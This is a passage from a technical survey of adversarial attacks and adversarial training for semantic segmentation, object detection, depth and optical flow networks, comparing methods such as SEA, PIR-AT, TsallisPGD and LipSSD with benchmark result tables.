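Their other, simpler approach is masked cross-entropy, which drops every misclassified pixel from the loss. This focuses the attack on the pixels that are still classified correctly, but an ignored pixel may flip back to the correct label, which can make the attack oscillate.

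The next table compares the influence of four pixels in a two-class problem. Each figure is (1 − p_y) times the weight, and only the proportions within a row matter. For CosPGD, the two logits are assumed to be equal in size and opposite in sign.

| Loss | p_y = 0.9 (correct) | p_y = 0.6 (correct) | p_y = 0.4 (wrong) | p_y = 0.01 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
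| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Masked cross-entropy tends to do best at large budgets and the JS loss at small ones. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a large budget, the attack pushes flipped pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, so it can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary, so the attack has to account for pixels on both sides.

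### Attacking mIoU directly

All of these losses aim at pixel accuracy. An attack on mIoU faces another difficulty, since mIoU depends on counts from the whole test set and PGD works on one image at a time. Croce and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound. Leaving out the false positives can only raise the IoU, so

IoU_s ≤ TP_s / (TP_s + FN_s) = TP_s / N_s,

where N_s is the total number of pixels of class s. Averaging over the K classes gives

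mIoU ≤ (1/K) · Σ_s TP_s / N_s.

The right-hand side counts correct pixels, weighting each pixel of class s by 1/N_s. The attack can lower this sum separately on every image. In the road scene with nine times as much road as sign, each sign pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel. The resulting loss is masked cross-entropy with weights of 1/N_s, and the attacker estimates N_s from the training images.

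### The SEA ensemble

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) serves a similar purpose for segmentation models as AutoAttack does for classifiers. It attacks every image once with each of three losses: the JS loss, masked cross-entropy, and a class-weighted version of masked cross-entropy. Each run takes 300 steps of APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD.

Croce and colleagues noticed that their attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, although larger budgets brought accuracy down to zero. Each run therefore starts with too large a budget and shrinks it:

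1. Take 90 steps with a budget of 2ε.
2. Clip the result to 1.5ε and take another 90 steps.
3. Clip the result to ε and take the last 120 steps.

For nearly every loss and budget they tried, this did more damage than 300 steps at the final budget or three restarts of 100 steps.

The tester combines the runs by keeping the one with the lowest pixel accuracy for each image. Finding the worst combination for mIoU is harder because choosing a different run for one image changes the counts for whole classes. SEA uses a greedy search. It starts with the single run that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another run whenever that lowers the mIoU. The search usually stops improving after five to ten rounds, and it takes very little computation because the counts are already known.

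Raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. But all of SEA's attacks need gradients, so it may overstate the robustness of a network with gradient masking.

### Earlier defences under stronger attacks

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training), one of the first attempts to adapt adversarial training to segmentation. It adds extra branches to the network during training and divides the pixels among them, and half of its training images are clean. On Pascal-VOC, Croce and colleagues measured 92.8% clean pixel accuracy for the published network. With perturbations of up to 2/255, accuracy fell to 3.9% under SegPGD, 7.1% under CosPGD and 0.2% under SEA, which also reduced mIoU to 0.1%.

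Plain adversarial training can fail just as badly if the training attack uses too few steps. Croce and colleagues trained a network on ADE20K for 128 epochs with two PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. Its pixel accuracy was 73.4% on clean images but only 0.8% under SEA at 1/255, a quarter of the training budget. By contrast, two steps are enough to train robust ImageNet classifiers in 50 epochs.

Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded that DDC-AT relies on gradient masking. One of the attacks that helped them show this raises the cross-entropy loss while pushing the backbone's features towards a random vector. They also compared networks trained on different mixtures of clean and attacked images, and found that training only on attacked images was key to gaining any robustness.

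The 2024 study by Halmosi and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, using ten attacks with a budget of about 8/255 and keeping the most damaging result for each image. It also covers SegPGD-AT, which trains networks on SegPGD attacks. The inventors of SegPGD-AT had reported 17.0% mIoU at 8/255 under 100 steps of SegPGD but had not released the network, so Halmosi and colleagues retrained it with the inventors' code. These are the results for PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on Pascal-VOC.

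| Training | Attacked images | Clean pixel accuracy | Pixel accuracy under attack | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 91.85% | 0.00% | 68.87% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | half | 91.42% | 0.00% | 67.53% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 3 steps | half | 91.23% | 0.51% | 66.73% | 0.06% |
| SegPGD-AT | half | 88.19% | 0.19% | 51.59% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 3 steps | all | 79.26% | 39.25% | 24.31% | 5.37% |
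| SegPGD-AT | all | 79.12% | 46.15% | 23.27% | 5.88% |

No network trained on half clean images kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy under attack, on either Pascal-VOC or Cityscapes. In image classification, by contrast, averaging the clean and attacked losses lowered robust accuracy by only about four points in the *Generalist++* experiments. Halmosi and colleagues did not try other proportions of clean images, so it isn't clear how many a trainer can safely include.

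Training only on attacked images gives some resistance but greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. On Pascal-VOC, clean mIoU falls by about two thirds, and the clean pixel accuracy of 79% is barely better than labelling everything as background. The PGD network trained on attacked images labels only 40.59% of the object pixels correctly without an attack, and 8.15% with one. On Cityscapes, SegPGD-AT does better, with 69.84% pixel accuracy under attack, but its clean mIoU is 31.19%, compared with 66.28% for ordinary training.

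Testing a DDC-AT network with a single attack could easily have overstated its robustness. On Cityscapes, the network kept 83.37% pixel accuracy under the weakest of ten attacks, but only 0.63% under the strongest and 0.04% under all ten together.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Trainers normally start with a backbone from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has no robustness. Adversarial training then has to make the backbone robust and teach it segmentation at the same time, using far fewer images. Pascal-VOC, for instance, has only 8,498 training images in Croce and colleagues' setup. Their method, PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), starts with a backbone that is already robust:

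1. Take an ImageNet classifier that someone has already trained adversarially at 4/255. Their main choice is a ConvNeXt-T, with 72.7% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet.
2. Attach a decoder with random weights.
3. Train the whole network on attacked images only, using five PGD steps, ordinary cross-entropy and a budget of 4/255.

Croce and colleagues also tried their new attack losses in the third step, but found no improvement over cross-entropy. This makes sense for the JS loss, because its gradient vanishes for confidently wrong pixels, the pixels that training most needs to correct.

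The next table shows results on Pascal-VOC for the ConvNeXt-T with a UPerNet decoder. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, and the attack is SEA.

| Starting backbone | PGD steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% / 77.4% | 2.6% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1% / 76.3% | 86.5% / 59.6% | 44.1% / 16.6% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% / 75.9% | 86.7% / 60.8% | 50.2% / 21.0% |
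| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 28.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% / 75.5% | 88.6% / 64.8% | 71.5% / 35.1% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |

The last row is the main PIR-AT network. (Elsewhere the paper gives its clean mIoU as 75.9%.) Ordinary training reached 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mIoU, so robust training lowered performance on clean images only slightly. At 8/255, twice the perturbation size used in training, the network keeps 71.7% pixel accuracy and 34.6% mIoU. Labeling every pixel as background would give 74% pixel accuracy, so the network's pixel accuracy alone is little evidence of robustness, but its mIoU is about ten times what that labeling would score.

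The fifth row shows that an ordinary backbone gets equally good results after 300 epochs of training. PIR-AT needs a sixth as much training, provided someone else has already trained the robust classifier. Such classifiers are freely available, for example from RobustBench.

The choice of backbone matters too. PIR-AT with PSPNet and a ResNet-50, the combination used in the DDC-AT experiments, has 81.5% pixel accuracy and 47.7% mIoU at 4/255, but only 50.6% and 11.2% at 8/255. Replacing ConvNeXt-T with the larger ConvNeXt-S raised mIoU at 8/255 by less than two points and slightly lowered pixel accuracy.

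ADE20K is much harder, with seven times as many classes. The cells again give pixel accuracy and mIoU. The first four rows use the ConvNeXt-T with UPerNet, and the last uses Segmenter, a transformer less than half as large.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 75.5% / 41.1% | – | – |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 128 | 68.0% / 26.1% | 52.2% / 12.8% | 24.5% / 3.3% |
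| PIR-AT | 32 | 68.8% / 25.2% | 56.2% / 13.7% | 30.6% / 5.0% |
| PIR-AT | 128 | 70.5% / 31.7% | 55.5% / 17.2% | 26.4% / 4.9% |
| PIR-AT, Segmenter | 128 | 69.1% / 28.7% | 55.3% / 14.9% | 33.3% / 5.3% |

PIR-AT lowers clean mIoU from 41.1% to 31.7%, a relative drop of almost a quarter. Under attack at 4/255, the network still labels 55.5% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU of 17.2% is less than half that of the ordinary network on clean images. Longer training helps rare classes more than overall robustness. Between 32 and 128 epochs, mIoU at 4/255 rose by 3.5 points while pixel accuracy fell slightly.

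To check for gradient masking, Croce and colleagues attacked other Segmenter networks and tested the resulting images on the PIR-AT network. At 8/255, its pixel accuracy was 68.6% on images computed on an ordinary network and 63.1% on images from a network with plain adversarial training. SEA, with direct access to the PIR-AT network's gradients, lowered its accuracy to 33.3%. If those gradients were useless, the images from the other networks would probably have lowered accuracy at least as much.

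Croce and colleagues did not try synthetic training images or adversarial weight perturbation. Both have helped classifiers, so they might also improve PIR-AT's scores. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which collects published results, lists PIR-AT among the robust methods but concludes that segmentation networks still need to become significantly more robust.

### Do these networks give up small objects?

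Halmosi and colleagues argue that the PIR-AT networks sacrifice small objects to protect large ones, and that this doesn't show in the usual scores. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 9,000 pixels, which the network labels perfectly, and another contains a bird of 1,000 pixels, which an attack erases. The IoU for birds over both images together is 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%, but the average of the two images' separate IoUs, 100% and 0%, is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues therefore also report per-image mIoU, which they compute for each image separately and then average.

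The table shows their results for the PIR-AT network with ConvNeXt-T on Pascal-VOC at about 8/255. The last column gives the scores under the weakest of the ten attacks on this network.

| Measure | Clean | All ten attacks | Weakest attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75% | 71.84% | 92.37% |
| Pixel accuracy on objects only | 86.39% | 52.99% | 83.70% |
| mIoU over the test set | 72.09% | 32.79% | 69.07% |
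| Per-image mIoU | 74.07% | 13.20% | 20.02% |

Under attack, per-image mIoU falls from 74.07% to 13.20%. The larger ConvNeXt-S does no better, falling from 75.11% to 12.89%. SegPGD-AT trained on attacked images alone has almost the same per-image score under attack, 13.31%, although its mIoU over the test set is far lower. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that PIR-AT looks much more robust mainly because it protects the largest objects. In their example pictures, the attacks delete small birds completely but leave more of a large one.

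The last column of the table makes it doubtful how much of the fall comes from erased objects. The weakest attack lowers pixel accuracy by less than half a point and the usual mIoU by three points, but per-image mIoU still drops to 20.02%. Erased objects can't explain a score that low. If an attack erased the only object in a picture and left the background alone, the background's IoU would stay high and the picture would still score nearly 50%.

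Stray labels are a more likely cause. A class that is absent from a picture gets an IoU of zero if the network predicts it at even one pixel. If the network labeled a picture of a bird perfectly except for three stray pixels, each assigned a different absent class, the per-image mIoU would fall from 100% to about 40%. The fall to 13.20% therefore probably overstates how many small objects disappear. The clean and attacked scores may also have been computed with different rules for absent classes.

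The other scores are better evidence for the concern. Under the ten attacks, accuracy falls by 33 points on object pixels, compared with 21 points on all pixels. The network then mislabels nearly half of the object pixels, which are the ones that matter to someone relying on it to find pedestrians.

Small objects also seem to be easy to attack under a different threat model. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that changes only a few pixels and uses only the network's predictions. In street scenes, the scores for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders dropped sharply within about 200 queries. Adversarial training appeared to help against this attack mainly on the high-resolution images of Cityscapes, perhaps because a larger image gives the attacker more places to search.

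### PIR-AT under newer attacks

Matyasko and colleagues provide a more recent test of the PIR-AT networks. Their attack, TsallisPGD, replaces cross-entropy with

L_q = ( 1 − p_y^(1−q) ) / ( 1 − q ),

which multiplies the cross-entropy gradient of each pixel by p_y^(1−q). At q = 1 the weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At q = −2 the weight is p_y³, which is 0.73 for a pixel with p_y = 0.9 and one in a million for a pixel with p_y = 0.01. A pixel has roughly the most influence when

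p_y = (1 − q) / (2 − q),

or 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. No single value of q worked best across datasets, networks and budgets. The attack therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 over 300 steps, starting with pixels that the network labels correctly and with confidence. Matyasko and colleagues picked this range from six candidates using separate validation images.

The table below compares the attacks on the main PIR-AT network for Pascal-VOC. The last row combines separate attacks with different fixed values of q, the same way SEA combines its three attacks.

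| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% | 28.1% / 5.5% |
| TsallisPGD, one run | 88.7% / 64.7% | 72.8% / 39.0% | 30.7% / 9.7% |
| Several values of q combined | 88.6% / 64.4% | 71.2% / 36.3% | 27.2% / 7.3% |

The new attacks change the published PIR-AT figures little. They lower pixel accuracy at 8/255 by only half a point, and SEA still gives the lowest mIoU at the two larger budgets, probably because one of its losses targets rare classes. The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues, run with slightly different image sizes, came within 0.2 points of SEA's pixel accuracy. On ADE20K at 4/255, one run of TsallisPGD left the ConvNeXt-T network with 55.8% pixel accuracy and 18.9% mIoU, both slightly above the SEA figures.

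The same experiments show that the older attacks, CosPGD and SegPGD, are stronger than they had seemed. In Croce and colleagues' test at 12/255, the PIR-AT network kept 56.6% pixel accuracy under CosPGD and 45.3% under SegPGD, against 31.5% under masked cross-entropy. But they ran the two older attacks with plain PGD, and their own with APGD and the shrinking budget. When Matyasko and colleagues used APGD and the shrinking budget for every loss, pixel accuracy fell to 34.6% under CosPGD and 35.9% under SegPGD, while masked cross-entropy again gave 31.5%. Most of the apparent weakness of CosPGD came from the optimisation method. Ordinary cross-entropy remained a weak attack even with the better optimiser, leaving pixel accuracy at 53.1%.

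### Erosion-attack training

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose a new training attack, EroSeg, that works in nearly the opposite order to TsallisPGD. It begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, which tend to lie near the edges of objects or in areas of complex texture. At each step t it raises the threshold to

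τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t),

which is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. Segmentation networks use neighbouring pixels to correct doubtful ones, and the idea is to wear down this support from the weakest points outwards. The attack also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

The best network trained with this attack on Pascal-VOC is a DeepLabv3 trained with seven attack steps, which has a clean mIoU of 71.49%. At 8/255, its mIoU is 39.88% under ten-step PGD and 26.59% under 20-step PGD. Training with RP-PGD, the strongest earlier method in the paper, gives 26.01% under 20-step PGD.

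These tests are too weak to show that the network is robust. Its mIoU fell by a third when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. Song and colleagues did not use SEA or compare their method with PIR-AT. Their training objective also adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones, much like the half-clean training that failed in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. In the erosion paper, the same DeepLabv3 trained with seven-step SegPGD has 24.55% mIoU under 20-step PGD. The DeepLabv3 that Halmosi and colleagues trained with SegPGD, keeping half the images clean, had 0.01% under their ten attacks.

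## Making object detectors, depth and flow networks robust

Like segmentation networks, most object detectors take their backbone from an image classifier. The rest of the detector, called the head here, uses the backbone's features to draw a box around each object and name its class. An attacker can cause more kinds of error in a detector than in a classifier, because a detector can name the wrong class, misplace the box, miss an object or find one that isn't there.

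### Boxes, scores and average precision

For each box, a detector outputs four numbers for its position and size, and a probability for every class, including "background". It usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and drops the others.

Testers compare a predicted box with the true one by their IoU, which for boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size lies 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

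Average precision (AP) also uses the scores. The tester sorts all detections of one class from highest score to lowest and goes down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the average of this precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and the detector reports a correct box for one dog with a score of 0.9, a false box with 0.8 and a correct box for the other dog with 0.7. Precision is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 83%. If an attack erases the last box, AP falls to 50%.

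AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and averages over all classes. On COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects, plain AP also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box above would pass only four of the ten.

### Two losses to attack

A detector's training loss has two parts for each object k:

L = Σ_k [ l_cls(k) + l_box(k) ].

An object detector's training loss combines a classification loss, such as cross-entropy, with a loss that grows with the distance between the predicted and true box coordinates. An attacker can run PGD on either loss or on both.

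Attacking either a detector's classification or its localization usually damages the other too. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) attributes this to the shared backbone and to non-maximum suppression, which uses both scores and positions. When Zhang and Wang attacked an ordinary SSD, an early and fast detector, with a budget of 2/255, its AP50 on Pascal-VOC fell from about 72% to about 4%. Some objects vanished, others changed class, and new ones appeared.

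### The first adversarially trained detectors

The input gradients of the two losses differ in size and often in direction. Zhang and Wang argued that an attack on the total loss would suffer from this conflict, so they kept the two attacks apart during training:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image.
2. Take one sign step that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss.
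3. Compute the total loss for both results and keep the image with the higher one.
4. Update the weights on that image.

They trained SSD networks on Pascal-VOC with a budget of 8/255. The figures are AP50.

| Training attack | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Classification loss | 46.7% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Box loss | 51.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
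| Total loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Stronger of the two | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Choosing the stronger attack gave the best overall result but lowered clean AP50 by 24 points. On COCO, clean AP50 fell from 39.8% to 27.8%, while AP50 under RAP, an attack that uses both losses, rose from 2.8% to 16.5%.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed a different problem. One object with a huge loss can dominate the attack, and so can a class with many boxes in the picture, leaving other objects almost untouched. They capped each loss at 6 and averaged within each class before averaging over classes:

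L = (1/C) · Σ_c (1/n_c) · Σ_j [ l_cls(j) + l_box(j) ].

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of boxes matched to class c, and j runs over those boxes. If nine boxes belong to chairs and one to a dog, the dog's box has a tenth of the weight in a plain average and half under this formula. Training used the "free" method with four repeats to save time.

The gains from class-aware training were small. On COCO at 8/255, it reached 14.2% AP50 under a ten-step classification attack and 15.5% under a box attack, compared with 13.0% and 13.4% for Chen and colleagues' own version of Zhang and Wang's method. Clean AP50 was about 24% for both, compared with 45.1% for ordinary training. On Pascal-VOC, where a picture usually contains fewer classes, class weighting brought no gain over capping the losses alone. Robustness also still differed greatly between classes. Under the class-balanced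 attack, the class-aware network's AP50 was 43.5% for cars and 3.3% for cows.

### Retesting with smaller steps

These tests used PGD with steps as large as the whole budget, which makes it hard for the attack to converge on a damaging change. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested the methods using 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. This was the most damaging of the four step sizes they tried. They also retrained most of the methods on Faster R-CNN, a more modern detector that takes larger images. The table gives AP50 on Pascal-VOC, first on clean images and then under the classification attack at 8/255.

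| Training | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% / 1.3% | 80.4% / 0.1% |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 55.3% / 19.6% | 60.0% / 18.2% |
| Class-aware | 54.2% / 21.0% | 58.2% / 19.1% |
| Attack on the total loss | 54.8% / 20.7% | 58.5% / 19.0% |

Attacking the total loss works as well as either special method, so the conflict between the gradients seems to matter much less than Zhang and Wang thought.

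*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) describes another defence, a network with a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, and reports 41.5% AP50 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues ran the released code and weights with the same perturbation budget, changing only the step size, and measured 0.7%. The component recognised only large changes, so it missed an attack that built up its change in small steps.

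### Starting from a robust backbone

All these detectors started from backbones trained only on clean images. Li and colleagues instead started from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, as PIR-AT does for segmentation. They then trained the whole detector on attacks against the total loss, using free training with four repeats, the AdamW optimiser and a backbone learning rate one tenth of the head's.

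This raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 19.0% to 32.2% under the classification attack, and from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images. The gain on SSD was smaller, from 20.7% to 25.2% under attack. Training Faster R-CNN with ten-step PGD gave almost the same AP50 under attack, 32.4%, but takes about ten times as much computation as free training.

The low learning rate matters because training on the new task can destroy the backbone's existing robustness. These results are for Faster R-CNN on Pascal-VOC, all with AdamW.

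| Starting backbone | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | full | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| From an ordinary detector | full | 54.2% | 20.0% |
| Robust classifier | full | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Robust classifier | one tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| Robust classifier | zero | 64.5% | 30.0% |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone is barely better than an ordinary one. Freezing the backbone and training only the head gives most of the benefit. But the gain doesn't come from the learning rate alone. With stochastic gradient descent at the full rate, the robust backbone reached 29.0% under attack, compared with 19.0% for the backbone from an ordinary detector.

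Training detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long did not close the gap. In segmentation, by contrast, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary backbone caught up after six times as many epochs.

### Results on COCO

Li and colleagues then trained three very different detectors on COCO with a budget of 4/255. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and refines them, FCOS predicts a box directly at each location, and DN-DETR uses a transformer to produce a set of objects. Each table cell gives clean AP50, then AP50 under the classification attack. The first three columns of results use a ResNet-50.

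| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | Adversarial, robust backbone | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2% / 0.1% | 41.2% / 18.6% | 49.3% / 25.5% | 55.4% / 32.4% |
| FCOS | 60.9% / 1.4% | 35.6% / 17.7% | 46.6% / 25.2% | 53.8% / 31.7% |
| DN-DETR | 61.9% / 0.2% | 44.8% / 18.4% | 49.1% / 27.7% | 52.0% / 32.0% |

When FCOS is adversarially trained, starting from the robust ResNet-50 instead of an ordinary backbone adds 7.5 points under attack and 11 points on clean images. Robust training still lowers clean AP50 by 13 to 14 points compared with ordinary training of the same detector, and lowers the stricter AP by 10 to 11 points. The ConvNeXt-T versions lose less relative to an ordinary ResNet-50 detector, but an ordinary ConvNeXt-T detector would probably score higher too, so that comparison understates the loss.

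Attacks reduce AP proportionally most on small objects. For Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50, AP falls from 15.0% on clean images to 5.6% under attack for small objects, and from 40.7% to 22.2% for large ones. An ordinary Faster R-CNN has 24.3% AP on small objects in clean images. Most of the additional errors under attack are missed objects and boxes drawn around background.

The detectors' scores under attack may be too high. Li and colleagues considered AutoAttack too slow for detectors, and some of its parts work only on classifiers. Their three attacks all follow gradients, targeting the classification loss, the box loss and a class-weighted sum of both. A longer or more varied test could lower the scores, as such tests often have for classifiers.

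### Is the backbone more important than the head?

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the head. With the same robust ResNet-50 backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of each other under the classification attack, although their heads have little in common. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Under the class-weighted attack, the three ResNet-50 detectors range from 24.0% to 29.3%, so the choice of head can change the result by about five points. ConvNeXt-T also improves clean AP50 by 3 to 7 points, so some of its gain under attack may reflect a better detector. But the share of clean AP50 retained under the classification attack also rises, for example from 52% to 58% on Faster R-CNN.

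A cleaner test kept the ConvNeXt-T design and changed only how the classifier was trained to resist attacks. One version had 44.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and the other had 48.8%. Detectors built on the more robust version scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under the classification attack. Attacks computed on one detector harmed detectors with the same backbone more than those with the same kind of head.

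Li and colleagues suggest that small changes grow as they pass through a network, so it is best to suppress them early. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of weights and trained only one half adversarially. On ImageNet-100 at 4/255, training the early half gave 38.56% robust accuracy under PGD, while training the late half gave 9.88%. Training the early half also gave higher clean accuracy, at 80.64% against 76.22%.

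They used this to redesign the three detectors, adding layers to the backbone and making the head smaller. The redesign raised AP50 under the classification attack by 0.8 to 1.6 points, and clean AP50 by about a point, without slowing the detectors. The training recipe also works for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. Panoptic quality, the usual score, was 20.6% under their attack, compared with 15.9% for an earlier robust network under a weaker attack.

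However, a robust backbone may not be enough if the rest of the network isn't trained on attacks. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) studied image encoders, networks that supply features for many tasks, in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They found that adversarial fine-tuning methods previously tested only on classification made performance on other tasks considerably worse, both on clean images and under attack. Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained on attacks again for the new task, even when they froze the backbone.

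### Limiting how fast the output can change

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) builds resistance into the network's layers instead of training on attacks. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does, measured in ℓ2. A chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix, and the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input is that matrix's largest singular value.

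Capping only the largest singular value lets the others shrink, which weakens the gradients and limits what the network can learn. LipSSD therefore pushes all the singular values of each layer's reshaped weight matrix M towards 1 by repeating

M ← (3/2)·M − (1/2)·M·Mᵀ·M

and then rescales the layer so that it stays 1-Lipschitz. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. LipSSD also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within groups. The part of the head that predicts box coordinates has no constraint, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict such numbers. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which improves clean AP50 but allows the output to change faster.

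The attack budgets are measured in ℓ2, so the scores aren't comparable with those at 8/255 in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 budget of 5, spread evenly over the 270,000 values in a 300×300 colour image, changes each value by about 2.5/255. On Pascal-VOC, under a 40-step classification attack with a budget of 3, LipSSD has an AP50 of 16.6%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary SSD. However, its clean AP50 is lower, at 56.6% compared with 78.7%.

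Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, using a training budget of 1. The table gives AP50 at a test budget of 5. The DAG attack pushes detections towards wrong classes, and the mislabelling attack is meant to change labels while leaving the boxes in place.

| Network | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | DAG | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
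| SSD | 78.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| SLipSSD | 65.1% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| SSD, adversarial training | 64.1% | 16.8% | 33.3% | 15.1% | 38.4% |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 53.7% |

At nearly the same clean AP50, adversarial training is far more robust than SLipSSD alone. Adding the Lipschitz constraint to adversarial training improves robustness by up to 15 points against attacks not used in training, but slightly reduces it against the two that were used. The constraint does not help against an attacker who can choose the most damaging of the attacks, which leaves an AP50 of 15.1% without the constraint and 13.2% with it.

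The results are better on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes. LipSSD has 76.8% clean AP50, three points below an ordinary SSD. Under the classification attack with a budget of 1, it keeps 65.3%, compared with 22.9% for SSD. On LARD, a set of simulated views of runways, LipSSD's clean AP50 is almost the same as SSD's, at 94.8%, but it keeps only 22.4% under the same attack, compared with 2.6% for SSD. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed.

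LipSSD provides no certificate. Unconstrained box coordinates, box matching and non-maximum suppression all make robustness harder to prove for a detector than for a classifier. Lébé and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses randomised smoothing to certify boxes and classes, but it ran the detector 2,000 times for each image.

### Depth and optical flow

A depth network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel, and an optical flow network estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. Their outputs are numbers, so testers measure the size of the error instead of counting wrong labels. For depth, they can use the average error in metres. For flow, they usually use the end-point error (EPE), the average length of the difference between the predicted and true motion. If a pixel moves 3 pixels right and 4 down and the network predicts no motion, its end-point error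 is 5 pixels.

These averages can hide large errors in small areas. An error of 1 pixel everywhere and an error of 100 pixels on 1% of the image both give an EPE of 1, but the second could mean that the network has gotten a pedestrian's motion badly wrong.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses a ten-step PGD attack that changes only the first frame F_1:

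max_δ EPE( true flow, f(F_1 + δ, F_2) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker who doesn't know the true flow can use the network's prediction for the unchanged frames in its place. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead tries to bring the prediction close to a chosen flow, such as no motion. In targeted attacks on RAFT, a widely used flow network, *CosPGD* (2023) outperforms PGD from about ten steps onwards.

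Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) showed in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* that an attacker who has a network's weights and both frames can push its output towards any desired flow. A single change meant to work on every pair of frames failed, so the attack has to be tailored to each pair. Invisible changes can also drastically alter the depth that a network estimates, as Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020) found in *Monocular Depth Estimators*.

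There is much less evidence on training depth and flow networks to resist small adversarial perturbations. Schrodi and colleagues mention earlier work that made stereo networks, which estimate depth from two cameras, more robust by adding attacked images to the training data. The defence in *Test-Time Defense* is applied only after training. A brief search of arXiv found no adversarially trained depth or flow network with reported figures for both clean error and error under a strong norm-bounded attack, though such results may exist. It is therefore unclear how much adversarial training would raise clean error.

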